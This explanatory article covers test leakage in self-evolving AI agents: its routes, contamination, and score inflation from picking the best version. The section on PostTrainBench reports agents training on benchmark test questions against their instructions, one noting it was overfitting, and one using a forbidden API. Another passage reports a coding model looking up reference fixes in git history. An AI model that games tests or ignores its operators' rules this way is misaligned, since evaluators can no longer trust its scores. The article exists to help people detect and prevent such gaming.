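# Keeping a self-evolving agent from training on its own test results

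## What a self-evolving agent is, and why its tests must be kept from it

A self-evolving agent is an AI agent with an automatic loop that changes it. As the agent attempts tasks, the loop collects feedback and uses it to rewrite the agent's weights, memory, skills, prompts or code. An ordinary agent (a language model that can call tools and work through many steps) changes only when its developers ship a new version. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, count an agent as self-evolving only if the changes come from its own experience and persist. A chatbot that forgets a correction when the conversation ends does not qualify.

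The feedback mostly comes from scored tasks, which people also use to judge how good the agent is. If the agent learns from the same tasks that produce its reported score, a rising score may mean that it got better at its work, or only that it got better at those tasks.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a software company runs an agent that fixes bugs in its Python code, and gives it 40 old bugs to practise on. Each bug comes with unit tests that pass only if the bug is gone. The agent that attempts the bugs, called the solver, works through all 40 and leaves a trace of each attempt, a step-by-step record of what it read, ran and changed. A separate process, the evaluator, then runs the unit tests and reports that 18 of the 40 attempts passed.

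The evolver, which is often another agent, then reads the traces and scores, works out what went wrong, and writes a fix. It finds that in nine of the 22 failures the solver changed a function without checking what else in the codebase called it. So it writes a short instruction file telling the solver to search for every caller first, and the loop commits the file so the solver has it from then on. The solver attempts the 40 bugs again and passes 26.

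The instruction file is part of the evolving state, which is everything the loop may change and carry forward from one round to the next. The solver's working notes on bug 17 are not part of it, because they disappear when the attempt ends. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a lasting configuration from an execution state that the system usually discards at the end of a task.

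Suppose the evolver also added a second line to the file, noting that refunds in the invoicing module round half to even. This line fixes one of the 22 failures but will help with almost none of the bugs the company will have next year. Both edits raise the score on the 40 bugs, and nobody can tell from that score how much each contributed.

Research systems follow this pattern closely. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) describes a solver and an evolver that are both sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single coding agent that did both jobs. It read the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposed a feature it lacked, and added the feature to its own source code. Over 80 iterations, its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. Throughout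 the run, scores on that benchmark also made the loop more likely to build on some versions than others, so the 50% is a score on tasks used for improvement. The paper also reports that the new features carried over to other models and benchmarks, which is better evidence of general improvement.

### What the loop can change

The weights are the numbers inside the language model, and changing them means training it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a full cycle of this kind. The model gathers or generates data, selects the useful part, trains on it and refines its answers, while an automatic evaluation layer runs alongside and steers the next cycle. Evaluation used this way is feedback, so however good it is, it cannot also serve as the test that outsiders rely on.

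Many systems leave the weights alone and change the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. A prompt is a standing instruction that the model reads on every task. Memory holds notes from earlier attempts, which the agent can look up when they seem relevant. A skill, in the format that EvoSkill v2 uses, is a folder with an instruction file and sometimes a few scripts. The agent solving the task always sees a one-line description of the skill and opens the file when the description fits the task. Harness code controls things such as which tools the agent may call and how often it retries. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the harness as faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, which give more stable results.

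Any of these can hold test answers. For someone guarding a test, they differ mostly in how easy the answers are to see. A reviewer can find the line about refunds by reading the text file, but can't spot the same fact by inspecting the weights it was trained into.

### Training tasks, validation set, held-out test

People who build such agents split their tasks into three sets. The evolver may read the results of the training tasks and learn from them. The builders use the validation set to choose between versions of the agent. The held-out test is used only to report a result, never to change the agent or pick a version. If the company in the example had collected 120 old bugs, it might give 40 to the evolver, use 30 to choose between versions, and keep 50 for the held-out test.

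Systems differ somewhat in how they use validation scores. SkillOpt, a rival system that Huang and colleagues ran for comparison, keeps an edit to its instruction file only when the validation score goes up. EvoSkill v2 also scores every round on validation tasks, but it hides those scores from the evolver, accepts every edit, and tests the result of the last round.

A run on SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of business spreadsheet tasks, shows how much training and validation scores can differ. The solver attempted each of 57 training tasks and 57 validation tasks three times. The table shows how many tasks in each set it got right all three times.

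| Skills in use | Training tasks (of 57) | Validation tasks (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| After first rewrite | 27 | 14 |
| After second rewrite | 36 | 10 |
| After third rewrite | not run | 11 |

The evolver read the training attempts but never saw the validation ones. Between the first and second rewrites, the training count kept rising while the validation count fell back. Judged by the training tasks alone, reliable passes had more than tripled. The skills did help on new tasks, but by less. On 104 held-out tasks, again with three attempts each, passes rose from 81 to 126 out of 312, or from 26% to 40%. On the training tasks, the share of attempts that passed rose from about a fifth to at least 70% by the second rewrite.

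Part of such a gap comes from lessons that fit particular tasks, like the line about refunds, and even a correct lesson can be this narrow. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. They let agents learn only from their own failed attempts, retried the failed tasks, and separately ran a held-out set with all updates switched off. The agents recovered some of the tasks they had failed but rarely made lasting gains on unseen ones. Their lessons were often wrong, but removing the bad ones did not close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that a manual check confirmed, recovery of the old tasks improved modestly in all five set-ups, yet in four of them the final held-out score was still no better than that of an agent with no lessons. The test was harsh because the agents never learned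 from a success; agents that could learn from successful attempts improved more on unseen tasks.

Picking the version with the best score inflates the reported score even when no version has learned anything. If 20 versions of the coding agent each have an even chance of fixing any bug, the true pass rate of each is 50%. When each is scored on 50 validation bugs, luck typically moves a measured score by about 7 points. The best of the 20 will on average show about 63%, and the extra 13 points are luck. Adaptive reuse, where earlier scores on the same tasks also guide what the loop tries next, inflates the score further.

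Both effects break the same guarantee. If an agent is fixed in advance, its average score on freshly drawn tasks is an unbiased estimate of its performance on new tasks from the same source. This no longer holds once the agent's state depends on the tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined three systems that evolve harnesses and found that gains on the tasks used for the search often failed to transfer to held-out tasks, and that checking edits against a validation set was not enough to prevent overfitting.

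### Temporal isolation

Setting aside a held-out test is easy to promise. In a loop that may run for weeks, the promise has to be about order, meaning what the loop had already read when somebody took the measurement. Write S_k for the evolving state after k updates, and F_k for the feedback that the loop collects with that state. Then

S_(k+1) = U(S_k, F_k)

where U is the update, whatever the evolver does to turn one state into the next. Write T for the held-out test, including its tasks, its answers, the traces of attempts at it and the scores. To report a result, someone freezes a state S_n, which means fixing it and switching off all updates, and runs the solver on T. Temporal isolation puts two conditions on that report:

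1. None of the feedback from F_0 to F_(n-1) depends on T, and neither does the decision to report S_n instead of some other state.
2. Once anyone releases results on T to the loop, T is retired. Its tasks may become training tasks, but they no longer serve as a test of any later state.

"Depends" includes indirect influence. *Eureka* (2026), on a system for scientific discovery, offers a more exact definition. Information has leaked if changing the contents of the sealed test would change the feedback the loop receives, even though everything the system may legitimately use stayed the same. The crudest leak is a test answer that appears in a prompt, but *Eureka* also lists the system's design, its document retrieval, the feedback that drives evolution and the evaluator's signals as channels. By this standard, an engineer who looks at the test score and then adjusts the evolver's instructions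 has become part of the loop.

The rule restricts what information reaches the agent and leaves researchers mostly free to choose when to test it. Under the protocol in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), researchers freeze the agent's state at every step and test a read-only copy on held-out episodes, which yields a curve of scores instead of a single score. This is compatible with temporal isolation as long as none of the scores enter the agent's loop until the last one has been recorded.

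Retired tests are hard to replace, so people will want to bend the rule. *AgentEvolver* (2026) reports a case in which a trading strategy from an agent's run lost 15.71% on held-out data, while a buy-and-hold benchmark gained 47.72%. The strategy also failed five of seven criteria fixed in advance. *AgentEvolver* rules out repairing the strategy and testing it again on the same data, because a test whose results have influenced a revision is no longer untouched evidence about that revision. A new study needs data that the agent has not been exposed to. However, a score that S_n earned before the release remains a fair measurement of S_n.

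Papers usually use the terms "held-out" or "offline" evaluation, often for the same practice as temporal isolation. In *EvoAgentBench* (2026), for instance, the methods being compared get no information from the test side while they build up their state, and receive a test prompt only when the test runs. "Temporal isolation" refers to the ordering rule itself, which needs its own name because tasks that are held out at first can later end up in the training material. It differs from what Ren and colleagues call temporally shifted evaluation, which means testing on tasks constructed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

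### Contamination before the test and contamination by the test

The first condition applies to the feedback but not to S_0, the state before any update. The language model in S_0 may already have been trained on the test. In ordinary contamination, the text of a published benchmark gets into a model's training data before anyone runs the test.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark whose answers reached the models it was meant to test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had released in August 2024. The 500 problems come from public GitHub repositories, where the human-written fixes are also public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. In some cases, all three could reproduce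 the original fix or the exact wording of the problem, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID alone. In another case, while solving a problem in the Django web framework, GPT-5.2 recalled from the release notes a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description did not ask for.

OpenAI compares this to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. It found evidence that exposure made success more likely, but did not estimate how many points exposure added to scores. It also objected to the quality of the benchmark, finding serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks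 were broken.

Contamination of the model's training data raises the score at both the start and the end of an evolution run. Zhang and colleagues thought it likely that language models had been trained on SWE-bench, but they kept the model frozen, so whatever it remembered was there both when the agent scored 20% and when it scored 50% (though a better harness may have drawn out more of it). Leakage through the evolution loop begins during the run, so it looks like improvement. Huang and colleagues warn that an optimizer that reads the test tasks can produce a run indistinguishable from a successful one.

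Testing a self-evolving agent can create the data that contaminates the test. The company's 50 locked-away bugs may never have been on the internet, so no model has trained on them. But one test run leaves 50 traces on a disk, each with attempted fixes, error messages and a score. If the evolver reads those traces in the next round, the private test becomes training material after a single use. Contamination can also happen within a test run if nobody froze the solver's memory, because the solver can take notes on bug 3 and look them up while working on bug 4.

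Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of leakage from contamination of the model's training data in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*. They argue that learning from one task to the next is legitimate in itself, since human engineers do it too. It becomes leakage when the memory keeps growing across the test tasks in the wrong order, so that an agent attempts one competition with notes from a later competition that built on the earlier one's winning solution. MLE-bench, a benchmark made from 75 machine-learning competitions, has paused new submissions to its leaderboard partly because of complaints about such practices.

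## Finding the routes by which test material reaches training

After one test run, material from the company's 50 held-out bugs is in the traces, the evaluator's log, any notes the solver saved to memory, and whatever an engineer remembers from reading the failures. Before starting the loop, the people who run it can list every place that will hold test material and every source the loop reads, then check whether anything can pass from those places to those sources.

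*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) contains a good first draft of two lists, the material to protect and the places to keep it out of, written for agents that train language models. It reserves six kinds of material for evaluation: a benchmark's questions, its answers, worked solutions, the tool calls a correct response should contain, scoring rubrics, and any transformation of these. It bars them from five places: training sources, text that a model rewrites into training data, material for diagnosing failures, prompts for generating new data, and examples. Pairing each kind of material with each place gives 30 combinations to check, and a loop that keeps a memory or shares files between runs has more.

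| Route | What flows | What it changes | Sign it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions or answers used as training data | Task wording, answers, rubrics | Weights, or examples in prompts and skills | Copies of test tasks in the training files; a jump on one benchmark only |
| Traces and failure reports from test attempts | Error messages, expected values, details of failed tasks | Skills, prompts, code, newly generated training data | Edits about things that no training task involved |
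| Memory written during testing | Notes from one test task to the next | Memory | Scores that depend on the order of the tasks |
| Stores shared between agents or runs | Files, caches, skill libraries, web pages | Anything the solver or evolver can look up | A trace in which the agent opens material from another run |
| Datasets derived from a benchmark | Paraphrases, translations, variants of test tasks | Weights | Matches in meaning, often with no match in wording |
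| People who read test failures and adjust the agent | A diagnosis of what went wrong | Settings, instructions to the evolver, choice of version | Manual changes soon after a test run |

Most of these signs can have innocent causes, but they are good reasons to investigate. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how one of the company's coding models suddenly took first place on a leaderboard, ahead of much bigger and more mature models. The developers became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. They found that the containers holding the tasks still included each project's git history, where the agent could look up the reference fix. They removed the history easily, but then found other shortcuts, including one that they could not close by changing the benchmark alone.

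### Test questions in the training data

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a task that left this route wide open. Each agent received a small base model, the name of a benchmark, and 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet had the post-training that turns it into a useful assistant. The agent had to train the model to score as high as possible on the benchmark, with no training data or starter code but free use of web search. In effect, the agent was the evolver and the small model's weights were the evolving state.

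The study tested all 28 combinations of four base models, of up to about 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and medical advice. The instructions prohibited training on the benchmark's test questions or answers, changing the evaluation script, and starting from any model other than the assigned one. Afterwards an LLM judge, an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code from each run to decide whether it had broken the rules on data and models. If the judge found a violation, the run received the untrained base model's score.

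The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, up from 7.5% for the untrained models. Those models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, and their makers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%.

Even a run with no violations did not meet the standard of temporal isolation. The agents could run the evaluation script on the benchmark as often as time allowed, and the judge's instructions let them look at the questions. They were therefore using the test as a validation set, and scores can reveal information about a test even when no question or answer leaks.

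The agents' logs showed that they understood the rule against training on test data. In an extended evaluation with newer agents, the judge nevertheless raised 23 contamination flags across five agents, 12 of them for Opus 4.6 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues sorted the cases into four kinds:

1. Some agents loaded the benchmark itself as training data. MiniMax M2.5 took all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, and repeated them ten times. A comment in its code gave the purpose as overfitting to GPQA.
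2. Others wrote individual test problems into the scripts that prepared their training data. Opus 4.6 did this with problems from BFCL, a benchmark of function calling, and noted the sample numbers beside them.
3. Some studied the evaluation and generated new data to fit it. Opus 4.6 went through its model's BFCL failures by sample number and produced training examples for those exact failure patterns. Kimi K2.5 read the evaluation files of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and wrote data to match its themes and scoring criteria.
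4. Opus 4.6 also trained on CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a public dataset that includes problems derived from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions.

How much the agents knew varied widely. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, BFCL has a subset labelled "train" that contains the evaluation data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this and trained on the subset, doing so with three of the four base models. Rank and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning raising a score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, but they also report that the agent did not recognise what it had loaded. The CodeFeedback case may also have been a mistake, since the dataset's name does not suggest a link to HumanEval.

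The cases of MiniMax M2.5 on GPQA and Opus 4.6 on the BFCL samples are less ambiguous, because both agents labelled the questions as test questions in their code comments. Both had been instructed not to train on test questions.

Data written to fit the evaluation is harder to classify. The rule covered the test's questions and answers, and the agents had permission to run the test and look at it. An evolver should study failures on training tasks and write new examples to address them. Doing the same with failures on the test is leakage, but the agents' instructions did not state this explicitly.

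These cases call for different remedies. A corrected label or a blocked dataset would prevent the mistakes, and a fuller rule might prevent some of the unclear cases. Neither helps much against an agent that has read the rule and breaks it anyway. An agent may also stop following a written rule during a long run. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it could not use OpenAI's API to generate training data. At about hour seven, after several failed attempts at training, it used the API to generate the data. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the agent's context window, the text that a model can take into account at once.

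Rank and colleagues also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such openings, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. The evidence for this is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags, while Kimi K2.5 scored only 10.3% and broke the rules on four benchmarks. Kimi K2.5 had one run per combination, so at least four of its 28 runs broke the rules, the same rate as 12 in 84.

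Eight of the 12 flags for Opus 4.6 concerned HumanEval, and none involved SmolLM3-3B, one of the four base models. Opus 4.6 had three HumanEval runs on each of the other three models, and the judge flagged eight of those nine. This may be partly because public coding datasets contain HumanEval problems, and not only because of how the agent behaved. The judge could also have missed violations or flagged runs wrongly, and its instructions were to treat unclear overlap as disallowed.

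Newer agents score higher, but some of their runs are still flagged. The version of *PostTrainBench* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports a top agent score of 27.9% and still lists training on the test set among the problems. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) applies the same idea to models that handle audio and video. Its audits checked for contaminated training data, unauthorised file access, use of forbidden data splits and misuse of evaluation information. They flagged ten of the selected runs, including two by Claude Opus 5 and one by Claude Opus 4.8.

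A flag does not show how much the violation added to the score. The flagged Opus 4.8 run scored 65.2% on a benchmark where the base model scored 59.9%. After the audit adjustment, the average over three runs was 58.8%, slightly below the base model. One of the flagged Opus 5 runs scored 50.5% on an audio benchmark, where the adjusted average was almost the same, at 50.3%.

### Datasets and models derived from a benchmark

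Blocking a benchmark's own files does not block copies that other people have reworked. For example, one person may paraphrase the questions to make practice material, another may translate the paraphrases, and a third may merge the translations into a large collection under a new name. A search for the original wording will miss most of this material.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two Nvidia language models, reports that the developers compared their post-training data with 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 contaminated samples. They counted direct copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked solution methods as contamination, but not samples that only resembled a benchmark in style. The removed samples made up about 0.09% of the data, or one in 1,100, so a spot check of a few hundred would probably have found none. Yet the removed samples matched 1,808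 benchmark questions, about 6% of the total, across 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

Test material can also reach training through a downloaded model that was trained on it. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their own abilities into small, cheap tools. One task used RAID, a benchmark for detecting machine-written text. An agent running GLM 5.3 Flash downloaded an existing detector and mentioned in its final write-up that the detector had been trained on RAID. This was the only contaminated run out of 60, and the researchers replaced it with a new run under a longer list of blocked sites.

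The borrowed detector scored 0.857 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a clean run by Claude Opus 5 reached 0.925. An unremarkable score is therefore no evidence that a run was clean. The inventory needs a separate line for every dataset and model that the loop can download, with a note of what data went into it.

### Traces and failure reports from test attempts

A failure report can contain the answer to the task. When a unit test fails, the log usually prints the value the code returned next to the value the test expected. Suppose the solver fails one of the company's 50 held-out bugs, and the log shows its code returned 12.35 where the test expected 12.34. An evolver that reads the log can work out the rounding rule and write it into the instruction file without opening the bug or its fix.

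Test material reaches training by default if the loop saves test traces in the directory that the evolver reads each round. Summaries can also leak test information. A summary such as "most remaining failures involve rounding in invoices" contains no test task, but it directs the evolver to the errors that lower the test score.

Tracing each edit the loop has committed back to the training attempt that prompted it can reveal this route. If a new line concerns the invoicing module and none of the 40 training bugs touched that module, the evolver may have drawn on the model's general knowledge or read test material.

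Exact names are stronger evidence of a leak. One problem in SWE-bench Verified asks for Python type hints to appear in generated diagrams, and its hidden tests import a function whose name the problem description never gives. OpenAI points out that a model might come up with the name on its own, but many valid solutions fail because they lack it. Python's error message for such a failed import normally includes the missing name. If a solver fails this problem in one round and uses that exact name two rounds later, the error log is the first place to look.

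### Memory written during testing and shared stores

Wiping the solver's memory after a test keeps its notes out of the evolving state, but the solver can still use those notes on later tasks in the same test.

If the solver's memory is frozen, a task's position in the queue should not affect its score beyond chance. If the solver does better on late tasks, and still does after the evaluator reverses the queue, it is carrying something from one task to the next. A company may want to measure this carryover, for example to see how an agent improves over a year of bugs. It then has to report the result as a score for an agent that learns during the test.

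Shared stores are easier to overlook because each run can look clean on its own. Suppose the company runs two copies of its loop that share a skill library. Copy A finishes training early and starts its held-out test with updates still on, so it adds a skill based on a test bug to the library. Copy B is still training and picks up that skill, though it has never attempted a test task and its own logs contain no test data. Caches of model responses, search indexes and common scratch folders can also carry test material between runs. The inventory should therefore list everything that more than one run can write to, along with the runs that read it.

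An agent with web access can leave material for later agents on sites its operators don't control. In a March 2026 report on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, Anthropic described shopping sites that automatically turn search queries into permanent pages. Queries from earlier agents working on the benchmark stayed online, where later agents could find them.

### People who read the failures

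*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists places that public test material can enter, including training corpora, search systems, fine-tuning sets, prompt libraries and repeated development cycles. The last two usually involve people.

Suppose an engineer at the company reads a dozen failed test attempts, notices that the solver gives up too soon, and raises its retry limit from three to ten. No test text has entered the loop, so comparing files will find nothing. But the engineer chose the new limit because of how the agent did on those 50 bugs, and the next score on them will benefit. The change may well be good in general, and people seldom think of such changes as leakage, partly because they make them for good reasons.

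Choosing between versions is a common form of this. Nvidia's developers tracked the same benchmarks during training and used them to decide which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to keep. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* warns that contamination can then produce a worse final model as well as an inflated score, because a checkpoint trained on test questions can outscore a better one that was not.

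People sometimes need to read test failures, if only to find out whether a task is broken. A dated record of who looked at which results and what they changed afterwards makes this route into training visible. Without it, the only sign is a change to the settings a day or two after a test, and nobody will remember the reason for the change six months later.

### What contaminated data does once a model has trained on it

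Leaked data in a model's weights behaves less predictably than a leaked line in a skill file, which stays unchanged until someone deletes it. A test run right after the data leaks into the weights can be misleading. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) studied this in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* by deliberately contaminating models.

The researchers started from four base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, and trained two versions of each on about 25 billion more tokens, or word fragments. One version trained only on clean text. For the other, they scattered five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises), through the first 2 billion tokens. More than 23 billion clean tokens followed.

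Both copies then went through post-training on the benchmarks' training questions, which included no test items. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared two methods in separate experiments. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts and is rewarded for good ones. They used a variant called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of attempts at each question (here 16) and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The rewards came from simple rules, such as points for a correct final answer or for passing unit tests.

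The contaminated model's score on the leaked questions jumped when it trained on them. The advantage then shrank as clean training continued and was close to zero by the end of the 25 billion tokens, so a check at that point would have found little sign of contamination.

Post-training restored the contaminated copies' advantage. On GSM8K, the contaminated copy of each model scored more than 2 percentage points higher than the clean one after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, except for the smallest model after supervised fine-tuning. That model had the largest gap, about 4 points, after reinforcement learning. For the other models, the gap was wider after supervised fine-tuning. On MBPP, the researchers reported only the larger models because the small ones gave noisy results, and the gaps also exceeded 2 points.

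These differences are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and at an accuracy of around 60%, the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use gives a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way on the difference between two models. That margin does not include variation between training runs. Any one of these differences could therefore be due to chance, and the case for the effect depends on nearly all of them being in the same direction.

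Kocyigit and Yildirim also ran two tests they had not leaked, GSMPlus for maths and HumanEval for coding, to see whether the contaminated models had become better at maths and coding or only at the leaked questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models' extra advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did better on the other two, though by a smaller margin. The researchers suspect that the leaked questions served partly as high-quality practice material, and that the leaked text also helped by using the same prompt format as the test.

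Model size pushed the two methods in opposite directions. For maths, the researchers calculated

d = (contaminated − clean on GSM8K) − (contaminated − clean on GSMPlus)

so that a positive d means that the leak helped more on the leaked test than on the other one. With supervised fine-tuning, d grew as the models got larger. With reinforcement learning it shrank, and for the larger models it even fell below zero.

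These results do not show that reinforcement learning makes a leak harmless. GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so a model that remembers the originals may have an advantage on it too. HumanEval is not derived from MBPP, so it is the fairer comparison. Even if the whole gain were real skill, the model would have learned part of it from the test, and its score would no longer show how well it does on questions it has not seen. The study also covers only small models and exact copies leaked early in training, so paraphrased or repeated leaks may have different effects.

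When a loop trains weights, subtracting the first score from the last does not necessarily remove the effect of contamination in the starting model. In this experiment, the contaminated models started roughly level with the clean ones but, after identical clean post-training, mostly finished 2 to 4 points ahead. A before-and-after comparison would have counted those points as improvement.

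## What an agent can learn from test scores alone

Suppose the company closes all of these routes by moving the held-out bugs, along with the fixes, traces and logs, to a server that the loop cannot read. After each run, the evaluator sends back only the pass rate. No test text can reach the agent, but the reported score can still drift above the agent's true ability. When an engineer or the loop picks the version with the best score, that score tends to be partly due to luck. Each score also carries a little information about the test tasks, which the loop can use to decide what to try next.

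### The best of many scores is partly luck

In the earlier example, the best of 20 versions showed about 63% on 50 bugs, although the true pass rate of each was 50%. Now suppose the evaluator scores 150 such versions once each on 200 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one measured pass rate, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 points. The highest of 150 independent scores lies on average about 2.6 standard errors above the mean, so the winner appears to score about 59%.

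With 40 tasks the standard error is 7.9 points, and the winner appears to score about 71%. The number of tasks matters much more than the number of candidates. With 200 tasks, going from 150 candidates to 1,500 raises the winner's score only from 59% to about 62%. Keeping 150 candidates and going from 200 tasks to 2,000 lowers it from 59% to about 53%.

When an agent picks the candidate with the highest test score, that score tends to overstate how well the candidate will do on new tasks. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that are often confused: which candidate did best on the tasks used to choose it, and how well a candidate chosen this way will do on new tasks. The winning score is a fair estimate for the second question only if nobody searched among candidates for the best score.

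The 59% figure assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which they rarely are in practice. Twenty rewrites of one prompt will mostly fail on the same hard tasks. If the test contains many of those tasks, all the scores drop together and no candidate gains an advantage. When a share ρ of the error variance is common to all candidates, the expected gap between the winner's score and its true pass rate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Two independent versions with a pass rate of 50% get the same result, pass or fail, on half of the tasks. If they get the same result on three quarters of them, ρ is 0.5, and the best of 150 scores about 57% on 200 tasks instead of 59%.

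*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of agreement among 66 image classifiers built for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, enough to cut the winner's excess by more than a third.

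In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) found that correlation reduces the effect in working loops but does not remove it. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions into categories, handling bank customers' queries and solving school maths problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of tasks. In the main study, which Hu and Tang planned in writing before running it, the fixed set provided only scores, and the model saw examples of its failures only from a separate pool. They then tested the final instruction on 600 tasks that the loop had never used.

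The loop's own final score was 13 to 20 points above the held-out score when the fixed set had 16 tasks, and 1 to 5 points above it when the set had 256. On the bank queries, the 16-task loops' own scores rose 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below that of the starting instruction, a difference within the error. Roughly half of the error variance in the measured gains was common to all candidates in a round, because the loop compared them with the same current instruction on the same tasks.

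A small set can also lead the loop to choose a worse version. For the smallest model on question sorting, the real gain was 13.7 points with 16 tasks and 24.2 points with 256. But on the maths problems, the larger set made no clear difference, because hardly anything the loop tried helped.

Established tools have the same weakness. GEPA is a prompt optimiser that returns the candidate with the best validation score. When Hu and Tang gave it 16 validation tasks, its validation score on question sorting rose by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On the maths problems, the validation score rose by 6.2 points, although the program was 0.9 points worse. GEPA's developers report their published results on separate test sets, which avoids this inflation, but anyone who quotes the validation score used during optimisation as a result could overstate the gain.

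Keeping a change only when it scores better inflates the recorded gains, even if the loop proposes one change at a time. Suppose a change makes the agent 3 points worse and the measured difference has a standard error of 3 points. The change will look like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases, luck adds about 4.6 points on average, so the 3-point loss is recorded as an average gain of 1.6 points. This matters because bad proposals are common. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, between 4% and 39% of rewrites after the loop's first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction were improvements, depending on the model and task.

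All of this would happen even if the evaluator drew new tasks for every round. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from adaptive dependence, its term for the effect of adaptive reuse. The usual statistical corrections for running many tests no longer apply under adaptive reuse, because they assume that nobody used the test's results to design the candidates.

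### How much one score reveals

An exact pass rate on n tasks can take n + 1 values, from none right to all right. One submission therefore reveals at most log₂(n + 1) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For 200 tasks this is about 7.7 bits.

If a test consists of 200 yes-or-no questions, its answer key holds 200 bits. An agent needs at least 27 submissions to determine the whole key, since 26 scores cannot carry that much information. This lower limit is generous to the agent, because a score close to the expected one reveals less than a surprising one. If the answers are random, a submission yields about 4.9 bits on average, which raises the limit to just over 40. Either number of submissions is small for a loop that runs for weeks.

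The company's bugs have no such answer key, and an agent cannot fix a bug by guessing yes or no. The same limit still applies to what a score can reveal, but a few bits are enough to make the score misleading. Identifying the highest-scoring of 150 candidates takes at most log₂(150), or about 7.2 bits, and in the example above those bits alone added nine points to the reported score.

Evaluators often return more than one number. A list showing which of the 200 tasks passed can carry 200 bits, and it would take at least 27 overall scores to carry as much. Scores broken down by category or criterion carry an amount between that of one overall score and that of the full list. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied feedback on several criteria for leaderboards that track the best model so far. If there is one overall ranking, the test size needed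 to keep the best score accurate grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If there are several criteria that users can weight as they like, many more submissions become the best under some weighting, and each new record reveals information about the test. Once the number of criteria is proportional to the logarithm of the number of submissions, the required test size grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

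Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real multi-task benchmarks, making thousands of submissions to each. When the attack had access to per-task results for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all tasks, it ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When it had access only to new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. These attacks were deliberate, and the study does not show how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

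The information leaked by scores also adds up across teams. The ARC Prize, a competition on abstract reasoning puzzles, kept its test of 100 tasks private. By 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on it, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which describes such reporting as a slow information leak. The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting, but the number of scores does not measure how much overfitting took place.

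### When each submission depends on earlier scores

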